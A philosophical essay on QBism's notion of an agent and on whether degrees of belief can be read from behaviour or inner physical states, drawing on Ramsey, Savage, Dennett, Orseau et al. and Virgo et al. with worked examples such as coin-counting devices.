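Zwirn repeats a complaint by the philosopher Christopher Timpson that QBists have to say the seemingly contradictory "I am certain that p and it is not certain that p". The two halves are compatible because the first "certain" describes how strongly someone believes p, and the second describes whether p is guaranteed to be true. Fuchs and Stacey give the example of someone who believes wholeheartedly that a partner will never cheat, though the partner still might. The example does not explain why the probabilities that quantum theory recommends serve people so well, which Zwirn thinks is still an open problem.

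Calling a probability a belief also makes it harder to avoid asking who or what holds it. A notebook can contain information about a particle, and people casually say that a database "knows" their address, but hardly anyone would say that a notebook believes what is written in it.

### Agents and users

DeBrota and colleagues define an agent as any entity that can act freely on the world outside it in such a way that the consequences matter to it. A *user* of quantum mechanics is an agent that can also apply the quantum formalism as a norm. Fuchs revised both definitions in 2023. He made the two conditions for being an agent clearer by saying that it can act freely on the world outside it *and* that the consequences matter to it. A user must now actually apply the formalism in order to decide better, so a trained physicist who bets by horoscope no longer counts as one.

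Many agents are not users of quantum mechanics. Ivan, the hunter in *External observer reflections on QBism*, has never heard of the theory, but he acts on the world and cares how things turn out. Fuchs says much the same of Werner Heisenberg as he was in 1924, a year before he helped found the theory. Fuchs adds that Heisenberg was probably already "a user of probability theory".

That aside suggests a class between the agents and the users of quantum mechanics, made up of agents who apply the ordinary rules of probability as a norm. Fuchs doesn't define this class, but his argument about ants concerned it. If this class is narrower than the class of agents, showing that something is a QBist agent does not show that it has probabilities.

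The definition of an agent is deliberately broad. It doesn't rule out dogs, artificial life if there can be such a thing, or even euglenas, single-celled organisms that can swim towards light. It excludes electrons and any computer that picks its actions from a look-up table, a fixed list pairing each input with an output. A team of scientists who share their notebooks and calculations may count as one agent, and even as one user.

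### What "freely" and "matter to it" decide

Fuchs has different reasons for not counting the electron and the computer as agents. He grants that an electron may act autonomously on its surroundings, but finds it hard to believe that the consequences matter to it. He excludes the computer because somebody has wired it from the outside to make its choices deterministically. He describes such a computer as essentially a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation. Since a Turing machine can run any program, this description, taken literally, would rule out all ordinary deterministic software, not only a list of canned replies. Yet Fuchs leaves open whether IBM could one day build a user of quantum mechanics out of silicon and copper.

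We can't tell whether something acts freely just by watching it. Suppose we recorded everything a dog sensed and did for a year. A machine that looked up its responses in a large enough table could have behaved just as the dog did, given the same inputs. Any difference in freedom would have to lie in how the two work inside.

Calling a computer unfree because its internal workings determine its behaviour raises a difficulty peculiar to QBism. Fuchs and Stacey hold that nature is never bound to produce a result, even one that somebody expects with probability 1. On this view, the statement that a computer will follow its table expresses an engineer's very confident belief, and nothing in nature compels the computer to fulfil it.

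Perhaps the difference is who chose the responses. A programmer wrote the computer's table, whereas a dog learns many of its habits. But a euglena inherits its attraction to light, and a programmer can let a machine fill in its own table by trial and error. On this reading, the machine that learns might act more freely than the euglena.

If a Geiger counter picked the row of the table, the computer would no longer be deterministic, but few people would call it an agent for that reason. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends mostly on the phrase "matter to it". Fuchs explains the phrase by saying that we can fruitfully analyse an agent in teleological terms, meaning in terms of goals. Biologists do this when they say that a euglena swims towards light to feed by photosynthesis, and engineers do it when they say that a thermostat switches the boiler on to keep a house at 20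 degrees. If a fruitful analysis were enough, the thermostat would count as an agent, even though the temperature matters to the people in the house and not to the thermostat.

A stricter test would be whether the thing's survival depends on how its actions turn out. A euglena that fails to find light or food dies, while a thermostat in a freezing house may be unharmed. Experiments could settle this for most things, and electrons would presumably fail the test. But the test detects benefit and harm, so a plant that turns its leaves to the sun would pass, even though some people will think that nothing matters to a plant. Fuchs offers no test for either condition and says that the shortcomings of this part of QBism "will be quite apparent". He hopes for help from phenomenologists, philosophers who study experience from the first-person point of view.

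### Teams

Fuchs asks why Napoleon's Grande Armée should not count as a single agent for some purposes, or the physicists who carried out a quantum teleportation experiment as a single user. He quotes the physicist Jacques Pienaar on a volleyball team so well practised that all its members sense who should take the ball, though none of them had the thought first. DeBrota and Stacey draw a comparison with life insurance, where the buyer will never collect the money but pays because she regards her family as an extension of herself.

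Zwirn understands what it means for one person to have an experience, but asks what it could mean for a community to have one. Suppose Alice reads a detector at noon and tells her colleague Bob the result at one o'clock. DeBrota and colleagues hold that two agents cannot experience the same outcome, so if Alice and Bob are separate agents, they have separate results. If the team is a single agent, it is unclear whether it got its result at noon or at one. Fuchs concedes that treating teams as agents may conflict with other parts of QBism.

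A team can hold probabilities more easily than it can have experiences. For example, a collaboration can withdraw one of two conflicting probabilities without the team as a whole experiencing anything.

### Where the agent ends

If an experiment has no result without an agent, it matters whether the measuring instrument could be that agent. *What is Physics For?* (2026) traces the measurement problem to an ambiguity over which parts of an experiment are apparatus and which are quantum systems. QBists remove the ambiguity by making the apparatus part of the agent. Fuchs and Stacey mean this literally, and compare a measuring device to a prosthetic hand. They take the idea from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who wrote to Niels Bohr in 1955 that instruments were a kind of prolongation of the observer's sense organs. By 1958 Pauli was saying that an objective apparatus could record the result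 for anyone to inspect. QBists can't accept this, since such a public record would bring back the conflict between Wigner and his friend. On their view, when a detector runs overnight in an empty laboratory, there is no result until someone reads the log in the morning.

Pienaar (2020), in *Extending the Agent in QBism*, found it strange that nobody had attacked the view that an instrument is part of the agent using it. A physicist has to calibrate an instrument before using it, which means examining it as an object. But DeBrota and colleagues apply the word "measurement" only to an agent's actions on things outside itself. The physicist therefore can't measure an instrument that is part of her, yet she can experience a particle through it only if it is part of her.

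Pienaar answers that the instrument begins outside the agent and later becomes part of her. While it is still outside, she *tunes* it to the thing she wants to measure. Suppose she wants to know the current in a wire. She could grasp the wire, or she could connect an ammeter and look at the needle. The ammeter is tuned when, for every level of current, she gives

p(the needle shows that level) = p(she would feel that level by grasping the wire),

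whatever she believes about the state of the wire. The equation concerns only the current. It doesn't cover the pain, which is one good reason to prefer the ammeter. Tuning is therefore a relation among her own probabilities, and Pienaar can describe it without mentioning a true value of the current.

Once she trusts the ammeter, she may decide to treat reading it as a direct measurement of the wire. She then stops thinking of the ammeter as a separate object, much as someone with new spectacles soon stops noticing the lenses. Pienaar says she is free to make this change or not, and that neither choice exposes her to a Dutch book.

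He treats accuracy similarly. A thermometer marked in degrees can replace one that shows only "hot" or "cold", because its owner can ignore the finer marks, but not the reverse. By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, an instrument that can replace another in this way is at least as useful for every betting problem, whatever the rewards. So an agent can rank some instruments by what they allow her to predict, again without comparing them to a true value.

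This solves the problem of calibration, but it makes the agent an unfamiliar sort of thing. Pienaar describes a car going over a bump. A driver absorbed in the road feels the bump through the car as if the car were part of her body, while someone attending to the car feels a jolt in the seat. He counts these as two agents, even though the same woman could be either on different days. He also says that only the person having the experience can tell where her senses end, so nobody else can check the boundary.

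A holder who updates her probabilities on new evidence has to last longer than that. The rain bettor, for example, has to remain the same holder when she puts on her glasses to read the barometer. Pienaar works out how an agent is related to her extended self, but he does not claim to explain how one person emerges from all these agents. For the bettor's probabilities, at least, the natural holder seems to be the woman, and the glasses are something she uses.

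### Whether everything is an agent

Fields (2018), in *Autonomy all the way down*, argues that QBism makes every physical system an agent. He works from Fuchs's 2010 essay, which did not define "agent", described the universe as a community of autonomous entities, and extended the relation between observer and system to "every two parts of the world". Fields reasons that if human experimenters are autonomous, then so are particles. He relies on the "free will theorem" of the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen, according to which, roughly, if the past does not fix which measurement an experimenter chooses, it does not fix how the particle responds either.

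Fields draws some odd consequences. When a physicist uses a computer to monitor the beam in the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, we could equally say that the collider is monitoring the physicist's patience. The collider should then have beliefs about her, though we have no idea what they would be. Electrons would also be better at quantum theory than we are, because they appear to follow the Born rule exactly, while people are bad at probability.

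QBists now have an answer, because an electron that is autonomous but indifferent to consequences does not meet their definition of an agent. The remark about the Born rule is also weak support for counting electrons as agents. Electrons turn up in the proportions that a physicist who follows the rule expects, which makes her a good gambler but is no evidence that the electron is gambling. An electron also can't notice that it has broken the rule and try to do better. The collider is harder to dismiss, since it has elaborate systems for protecting itself from damage. If those systems make it fruitful to speak of the collider's goals, Fuchs has little ground for excluding it under his explanation of "matter to it".

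Fuchs and Stacey's 2025 paper separates agents from the basic events of the world. They say that the formalism of quantum theory presupposes an agent, but they reject an "ontology of the agent", on which agents would be the basic stuff of reality. As far as they know, the world might never have evolved any agents. They tentatively suggest that something like measurement happens everywhere and all the time, and that an agent's measurements are a special case. Two colliding rocks, which have no expectations, might then bring something new into the world. This would let Fuchs keep his autonomous universe without making every part of it an agent, but the difference between an agent's measurements and other events would still depend on the two conditions in the definition.

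Relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed, makes no such distinction. On this interpretation, physical facts hold relative to any physical system, whether or not the system is free or anything matters to it. DeBrota and Stacey explain that even a grain of sand can be an "observer", in the sense that other things have quantum states relative to it, just as they have velocities relative to it.

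The probabilities in Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics are not personal. As DeBrota and Stacey read Rovelli, a particle has one physically correct quantum state relative to a grain of sand, and so one correct set of probabilities. The grain doesn't hold these probabilities as beliefs, and it can't be incoherent. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) separates the two interpretations on similar grounds, since relational quantum mechanics admits facts that hold relative to a system and QBism does not.

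The relational view may still face the question about agents. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) argues that two no-go theorems, which show that certain plausible assumptions cannot all be true, count against treating every interaction as a measurement. It proposes that what counts as a measurement depends on the physical make-up and limits of agents like us. But it leaves open which interactions involve an agent, so the difficulty that Rovelli's example of a grain of sand seemed to remove returns.

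### Sanity and consciousness

Marchildon (2014), in *Why I am not a QBist*, finds QBism consistent and well defined once we say precisely what an agent is, "for instance, a mentally sane *Homo sapiens*". He still rejects it because he wants physics to describe how particles could behave so as to make quantum mechanics true, but he admits that this is a matter of preference.

Marchildon's definition limits agents to sane humans, but it is less precise about sanity than about species. It is also too narrow for QBists, who have left open whether dogs can be agents, and nothing in the rules of probability refers to a species. But it comes close to describing the users we know of. Marchildon doesn't explain why he includes sanity. He probably wants someone who can recognise a bad bet and change it, in which case a member of any species with that ability should qualify.

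Zwirn doesn't think QBists can treat "agent" as a primitive term. In ordinary probability theory, he argues, the user plays no part in the events. A coin lands heads or tails whether or not anyone has bet on it, so the theory doesn't have to describe the bettor. In QBism the agent helps to bring about the result, so QBists need to explain what can be an agent. This is a better objection than the complaint that the word is vague, since Savage could leave "person" undefined when no event in his theory depended on the definition.

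Zwirn then asks whether an agent must be conscious. He reports that QBists told him privately that they require only experience, though they admitted that experience is hard to separate from consciousness. They also told him that programming a computer to use quantum mechanics would not make it an agent, and that humans are the only agents known today. That is much stricter than the published definitions, which do not exclude euglenas.

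The disagreement arises because QBists describe outcomes in two ways. DeBrota and colleagues define the outcome of a measurement as the consequence of an action for the agent. A euglena that swims towards light and finds food has had an outcome in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. But QBists also say that outcomes are personal experiences. If that is the definition, a euglena without experiences never gets an outcome, and Zwirn is right that QBists have to say something about consciousness. They could drop this stronger claim, but then they would have to explain why a consequence nobody feels is personal to the agent in the way the story of Wigner's friend requires.

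None of this makes consciousness a condition for holding a probability. QBists require agents to have experience because of their account of measurement results, which goes beyond anything in Ramsey, de Finetti or Savage. Someone who accepts personal probabilities but rejects QBism can leave open whether holding one requires consciousness. A euglena might meet every condition for being an agent, and even have some faint experience of light, without having any degrees of belief. To credit it with degrees of belief, we would need evidence, most obviously from its behavior, that it expects some things more strongly than others.

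## Reading degrees of belief from behaviour

We infer other people's expectations from what they do. When someone picks up an umbrella, we conclude that she expects rain, and most of us reason the same way about a dog waiting at a door. If this evidence is good enough for people, then perhaps having a degree of belief is just a matter of acting in a suitable pattern, whether or not the holder can state or review the belief. The best-known example of this view comes from Ramsey's 1927 essay "Facts and Propositions", collected in *The Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (Ramsey, 1931). He allowed that we can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences.

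### The chicken and the crossroads

Ramsey suggested that we might call a set of actions a belief that p if they would be useful when p is true and not otherwise. The University of St Andrews's online history of mathematics calls the resulting rule Ramsey's principle: a chicken's belief about a caterpillar is true if and only if the chicken benefits from leaving the caterpillar alone.

The definition has to specify who benefits. A rock that props a door open is useful to the householder only if the door would otherwise slam, but nobody thinks the rock has a belief about the door. If the actions must benefit whatever performs them, the definition excludes the rock and a thermostat but includes an ant that avoids poisoned bait. The definition also identifies the chicken's belief only roughly. Leaving the caterpillar alone would be just as useful if it carried a parasite, so "harmful" fits the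 chicken's behaviour better than "poisonous".

The chicken's belief is all or nothing, but in "Truth and Probability" Ramsey worked out how to measure the strength of a belief from what the believer does. He thought the strength of a belief is how far we are prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the intensity of a feeling, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted".

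His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sets off along it. Across the fields he sees someone he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the less far he will go out of his way to check. Let r be the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the trouble of walking d yards to ask. If he asks, he gets r − f(d). If he doesn't, he gets r with probability p and w otherwise. At the greatest distance he would be willing to walk, the two options are equally good:

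r − f(d) = pr + (1 − p)w, so p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

If the right place is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and he would put up with at most 2 units of trouble, his degree of belief is 0.8.

This measurement requires no bookmaker, and the traveller need never have heard of probability. An observer could apply it to an ant that has lost a scent trail by measuring how far the ant continues before turning back to look for it. But the figure of 0.8 depends on knowing what the two destinations are worth to the traveller. If their values differed by 4 units instead of 10, the same walk would indicate a degree of belief of only 0.5.

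### Three seeds or a grub

Suppose a bird has found grubs under a certain flowerpot on some mornings and nothing on others. It can eat three seeds that lie in the open or turn over the pot, but a rival will take whichever it leaves. It chooses each about equally often, so an observer takes it to be indifferent. Let three seeds be worth 3 units to the bird, and an empty pot 0. Then

(degree of belief that there is a grub) × (value of a grub) = 3.

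The bird may put the probability of getting the grub at 0.3 and value the grub at 10, or put the probability at 0.6 and value the grub at 5. The expected value is 3 in both cases, so the bird makes the same choice. Infinitely many other pairs of numbers also fit that choice.

More choices can narrow this down. The observer might offer the bird a grub in plain view against different numbers of seeds. If the bird is indifferent at five seeds, the grub seems to be worth five times as much as one seed. But that assumes the fifth seed is worth as much as the first, which may be false if the bird is nearly full.

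Ramsey found a way to measure values without such assumptions. His method, adapted to the bird, begins with an event that the bird doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a light turns red or green. One lever delivers a grub on red and nothing on green, and another delivers a grub on green and nothing on red. If the bird wants grubs but doesn't mind which lever it presses, its degree of belief in red is ½. The observer can now use the light to measure value. Anything the bird finds exactly as good as pressing a lever is worth half a grub, anything exactly as good as an even gamble between that and a grub is worth three-quarters of one, and so on by repeated halving. If three seeds are worth 0.6 of a grub, the observer can conclude that a grub is worth 5 units, not 10, and that the bird's degree of belief that the pot hides one is 0.6, not 0.3.

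### What Savage's theorem proves

Savage turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem. In his system, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the person ranks all the acts. Among other things, his postulates require that the ranking contain no circles and that her preference between two acts depend only on the states in which their consequences differ. If she would rather get a prize if it rains than get the same prize if a red horse wins, she counts as finding rain more probable.

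Suppose a person would rather have a prize depend on rain than on 599 of the tickets in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery, but would rather have it depend on 601 of the tickets than on rain. Her probability for rain then lies between 0.599 and 0.601, and a larger lottery would narrow the range. Savage proved a theorem that refers only to her choices, not to what goes on inside her. If her choices satisfy all his postulates, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that measures how much she values each consequence, represents her as always preferring the act with the higher expected utility. (The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.)

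The word "exactly" hides an assumption. Suppose the rain bettor still thinks £0.60 a fair price for her ticket, but money is worth twice as much to her in wet weather, because she will need a taxi. Her possible gain of £0.40 then counts double, so the price is fair when

p × 0.40 × 2 = (1 − p) × 0.60,

which gives p ≈ 0.43. Her bets fit a probability of 0.60 if money is worth the same to her in all weathers, and 0.43 if it isn't. Further money bets can't separate these readings, because each bet depends only on the product of her probability for the weather and the value of money in it. Her choices could satisfy every one of Savage's postulates on either reading. His probability is unique only if we assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state.

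Savage also required the person to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including ones that could never occur, such as an act that gets her soaked by rain only if the day is dry. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, notes that this requirement has been widely criticised, and quotes James Joyce's verdict that what lies behind these uniqueness results is "mostly smoke and mirrors". An ant chooses between left and right, or between carrying a crumb and dropping it, and it will never rank more than a tiny fraction of the acts that Savage required. If its choices fit any probabilities, they will fit a range of them. This doesn't exclude the ant from holding probabilities, since people's probabilities can be vague too, but the range may be so wide that we learn almost nothing from it.

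Real people break the postulates, as Savage himself did with his circle of preferences, and the theorem assigns no probabilities to anyone who does. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that theorems of this kind can't define what degrees of belief are. It would be odd if Savage had no degrees of belief until he repaired his circle. A defender can say that a person's probabilities are the ones that make the best overall sense of their choices, even if the fit is imperfect. Elliott attributes a view like this to the philosopher Patrick Maher, who thought a perfect fit was sufficient but not necessary. However, this standard is much looser than Savage's, and two observers might apply it differently.

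### A rival belief function

Even perfect choices, with values that never vary from state to state, fit more than one account of belief if the observer may also vary the rule by which beliefs and values lead to choices. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, makes this point with a belief function b that runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1:

b(A) = 9p(A) + 1.

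If p gives rain 0.60 and no rain 0.40, b gives them 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, but b gives a certainty 10, so b breaks the addition rule, and it would still break the rule if it were rescaled to give a certainty 1. To predict choices from b, Zynda replaces expected utility with a different sum. Each state contributes the utility of its consequence multiplied by the state's b value, minus that utility. A ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise scores (6.4 × 1 − 1) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 5.4, which is 9 times its expected utility of 0.60. Every act scores 9 times its expected utility, so the new rule ranks acts in the same order as expected utility does.

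One might reply that b is only p on a different scale, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius. In a draft, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott tries to say when two such representations mean the same thing. The reply seems right for the bird, which expects a grub more strongly on some mornings than on others whether we write 0.6 or 6.4. But Zynda's example damages the common personalist argument that someone whose choices satisfy Savage's postulates must have coherent degrees of belief. We can describe her as having coherent beliefs and maximising expected utility, or as having incoherent beliefs and following Zynda's rule. It is reasonable to prefer the first description because it is simpler, but her choices don't require it.

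### The monk who wants nothing

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) asked whether someone could have degrees of belief without any preferences. In a passage that Elliott quotes, they imagine a Zen Buddhist monk who looks across a valley and believes the mountain on the other side is Everest, not K2. He won't bet on it, because he is "indifferent among all things". If every outcome has the same value u for him, any gamble is worth pu + (1 − p)u = u, whatever the probability p. His choices therefore can't reveal whether he is certain about Everest or has doubts.

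Elliott argues that it hardly matters whether a monk could be indifferent to everything, even to being kicked in the shins, because ordinary but limited preferences are often consistent with several sets of beliefs too. He accepts that what someone prefers at a given time doesn't always settle what she believes, but denies that Ramsey ever thought it did. Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be one of its causal properties, and compared it to arsenic, which is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. On this reading, the monk's confidence is what *would* guide him if he came to want something.

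That answer helps, but wanting something might also change the monk's opinions. Ramsey noticed a similar problem with bets, since proposing one may alter the opinion it is meant to measure. The answer also has to distinguish the monk from a rock, which is equally indifferent to everything. We can imagine the monk coming to want to climb Everest and setting off across the valley. A rock would need eyes, memory and limbs to act on a wish, and it would then no longer be a rock. The monk also has a lifetime of evidence, which may include maps of the Himalayas, and Elliott describes David Lewis's view that an interpreter should credit a person with beliefs that make sense given such evidence. But an observer who relies on the monk's senses and history is no longer reading his beliefs from his choices alone.

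Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, as Fuchs treats "agent". This easily allows for the monk, but it helps no more with the ant than Fuchs's approach did.

### The lectern and the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the most influential version of the behavioural view. In *True Believers*, he contrasts the idea that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at, with the idea that it is more like having style or talent. His own position borrows from both. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and well is a believer, and that there is nothing more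 to being one.

Dennett saw that the strategy of predicting behaviour from attributed beliefs and desires could seem to work on anything. We could attribute to the lectern in his lecture hall the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and an overriding desire to remain there. If we also assume that the lectern is rational, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that this prediction is worthless, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose the belief and desire to match. People, animals and some machines are different, since we often have no other practical way to predict what they will do.

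The usual test, as Biehl and Virgo (2022) put it in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, is that we should treat something as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour better than the physical stance does, where the physical stance means working from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. But "better" depends on who is predicting. Dennett imagined a Martian who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth. The Martian would not need to attribute beliefs to anyone, so by this test it seems that nobody would have any. Dennett replied that the Martian would miss patterns that are real but visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance. A person who overhears a phone call about dinner can predict that a car will arrive within the hour and that someone in it will be carrying wine. The Martian, who gets the same result from trillions of collisions, would find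 this success miraculous. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett describes these as "patterns in human affairs that impose themselves" despite endless physical disturbances.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the test into a calculation. They define a *device* by a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that its actions serve. An observer starts with even odds between the two, calculates how probable the observed movements would be under each kind of explanation, and applies Bayes's rule. The result is the observer's probability that the thing is an agent, and the thing itself need not hold any probabilities.

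One test compared two explanations of how a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, one treating it as a device and the other as an agent. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion rules. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. A wandering route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, was still strong evidence for an agent, because any simple rule would have had difficulty reaching that balloon. When the triangle turned every time it met a wall, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explained its movement better than a desire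 to avoid walls. Neither explanation fitted random movement well, and the odds for an agent were 0.92 to one, slightly favouring a device.

One trajectory headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The observer strongly favoured the agent explanation if its model of an agent allowed for a change of goal, and the device explanation if the model did not. Orseau and colleagues accept that such results depend on what the observer knows and can compute. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

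Orseau and colleagues informally discuss a stone and a thermostat. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For an ant, the better explanation would probably change with what it is doing. While it follows a scent trail, a rule about turning towards the stronger scent may predict its path well. If it carries a crumb around one obstacle after another and each time resumes its course for the nest, assuming that it has the goal of reaching the nest will probably predict its path better.

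But judging the ant to be an agent would not show that it has degrees of belief. Under the agent model in the grid experiment, the triangle already knows the map, so the observer infers its goal but not its degrees of belief. The general theory does allow for agents that are uncertain about their surroundings and learn about them. To find evidence of uncertainty in an ant, one would need to watch it choose between a likely small reward and an unlikely large one, as the bird did, and then separate its beliefs from its values.

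A rival test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. According to a passage quoted in the online discussion *Discovering agents*, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not change its behaviour if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, since designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, an ant that learned to avoid a route when it stopped leading to food would be an agent on its own, while an ant with entirely fixed habits would qualify only together with the natural selection that shaped them. A rock would fail by itself but might pass together with the householder who picked it as a doorstop. This test at least explains why we hesitate to call thermostats agents, since the intelligence we see in them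 is largely that of their engineers.

### A reading that fits everything

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which beliefs and goals an observer could attribute to a system without contradiction, rather than which description predicts best. Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. An attribution consists of an imagined environment, which represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings, and an event in that environment that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance that this event happens at least once.

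They prove that every system has some permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal. They also prove that for every deterministic system there is an environment in which its behaviour is the *only* optimal one. The proof formalises Dennett's lectern example by attributing to the system the belief that it must do exactly what it in fact does, and that doing anything else would make success impossible. On this interpretation, a rock stays put because it believes that moving would rule out success, and a thermostat believes the same about failing to switch on the heating at 19 degrees. An ant's behaviour has a similar explanation if it is deterministic, and at least a trivial one if it is partly random.

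McGregor and colleagues point out that the result is a problem for detecting agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues' 2018 test tries to do, because no pattern of behaviour is unique to agents. Orseau and colleagues can reply that their test penalises complicated explanations, and that a goal of "doing exactly this" is complicated because it has to list every move. That reply seems right, but it means that whether something counts as having beliefs depends mostly on how simple the explanation is. McGregor and colleagues have no measure of which attributions are better, but suspect that one might come from the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

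Their framework also shows how an observer can misread even a perfectly rational creature. Suppose a creature needs to succeed only once. Nine times in ten its first move succeeds and takes it to place X, and otherwise it fails and takes it to place Y. The creature can't tell the two places apart. In X only action A would bring a second success, and in Y only action B would bring a first. It should always choose B, because A could help only if it had already succeeded. An observer who thought it wanted success on the present move would conclude that it gave Y a probability of at least 0.5, when the accurate probability is 0.1.

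Limited memory also makes it harder to read beliefs from behaviour. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a road but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of taking the right one. McGregor and colleagues show that, in a version of this problem, no beliefs we could attribute to the driver would update as their theory prescribes for a creature with unlimited memory. Similarly, an ant that couldn't remember where it had been might act as well as its memory allowed without its movements revealing a history of beliefs in which each follows from the last by Bayes's rule. Biehl and Virgo look for such a history in a system's changing internal physical states, which an observer of behaviour alone doesn't see.

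## Reading degrees of belief from the inner states of a physical system

Someone who can look inside a system has evidence that its behaviour doesn't provide. A forecaster may change her mind on a day when she places no bets, and an ant's nervous system may register a blocked trail before the ant turns round. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) work out when an observer can consistently treat a physical system's changing inner states as changing degrees of belief. Like Dennett in his intentional stance, they treat attributing beliefs as a matter of interpretation, but they require the interpretation to fit how the system works inside.

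### From states to beliefs

Virgo and colleagues begin by defining a *machine* as anything that has a set of possible states and may change state when it receives an input. The change can be partly random. A turnstile that counts visitors and a stone that warms and cools with the air are both machines in this sense.

To read beliefs from a machine's states, an observer has to supply an *interpretation map* and a *model*. The interpretation map assigns each state a probability distribution over something hidden, such as which of two coins someone is tossing. The model gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis about the hidden thing, such as a 0.7 probability of heads if the coin is the one that favours heads.

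Suppose the machine is in state y, receives the input s and moves to state z. The map assigns a belief to y, and Bayes's rule determines what anyone with that belief should come to believe on learning s. The interpretation is *consistent* if the map assigns exactly this new belief to z. For every hypothesis H, and for every move the machine can make, it must be true that

(belief in H at y) × p(s given H) = (probability of s at y) × (belief in H at z).

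Dividing both sides by the probability of s gives Bayes's rule in the form the rain bettor used with her barometer. If the hidden thing can change between inputs, as the weather does, the model must also include the probabilities of those changes. The belief at z is then about the hidden thing after the change.

### Two coin counters

Imagine a device with two dials that count the heads and tails in a series of tosses. An observer can read it as learning about a coin of unknown bias, where the bias b is the probability of heads. If the observer takes the device to start with every bias equally likely, then after h heads and t tails the map assigns it a distribution proportional to bʰ(1 − b)ᵗ. From this it follows that

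p(next toss is heads) = (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

After three heads and one tail, the device "believes" that the next toss will be heads with probability 4/6, and its distribution over the bias is 20b³(1 − b). The next toss is heads. Bayes's rule multiplies the distribution by b and divides it by 4/6, which gives 30b⁴(1 − b). The map assigns this same distribution to the new state, with the dials at 4 and 1, and the probability of another head is now 5/7. The device only moved one dial by one place, without multiplying or dividing anything. Statisticians use this kind of shortcut when they choose a family of distributions that they can update by changing one or two numbers.

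A cheaper device keeps only the difference, heads minus tails, and now stands at 2. An observer can read it as deciding between a coin with bias 0.7 and a coin with bias 0.3. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 0.7/0.3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. If the odds were even at the start, they are now (7/3)² to 1, or 49 to 9, so the device is 84% sure that the coin favours heads. But another observer could read it as deciding between biases of 0.6 and 0.4, and then it is only 69% sure. Virgo and colleagues' own example uses 0.75 and 0.25. The starting odds are also up to the observer:

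| What the observer assumes | Belief that the coin favours heads, at 2 | The same belief after another head |
|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.75 or 0.25, even odds at the start | 90% | 96% |
| Bias 0.7 or 0.3, even odds at the start | 84% | 93% |
| Bias 0.6 or 0.4, even odds at the start | 69% | 77% |
| Bias 0.7 or 0.3, odds of 9 to 1 against the heads coin at the start | 38% | 59% |

Every row passes the test, and nothing inside the device singles out one of them. Still, the observer can only choose pairs of biases equally far from one half. Suppose someone read the device as tracking the odds that a coin has a bias of 0.7 rather than being fair. A head would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and a tail by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so a head followed by a tail would leave them at 0.84 of their original value. But that sequence returns the device to its starting state, and one state can't represent two different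 degrees of belief.

The second device's readings also fit the first device, because its two dials together give the difference between their values. After three heads and one tail, the first device can therefore be read as 84% sure that the bias is 0.7 and not 0.3, which makes the probability of another head about 0.64. The earlier reading gave 4/6, or about 0.67. This is awkward for a personalist, because a holder should have one fair price for a ticket on the next toss. If someone connected the device to a betting kiosk that bought such tickets for up to £0.67 and no more, the price would support the earlier reading, but without that connection the dials fit both. Virgo and colleagues accept that an observer can't choose between such readings by examining the device's inner dynamics. They leave open whether the observer could choose by using wider facts, such as what its designer intended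 or what natural selection favoured.

### Consistent but wrong

The test doesn't depend on the machine's actual surroundings. If someone keeps pressing the "heads" button, the first counter will become nearly certain that the coin favours heads, and its beliefs will still be consistent even though there is no coin. Virgo and colleagues want this result because a person can also reason well from a false picture of the world.

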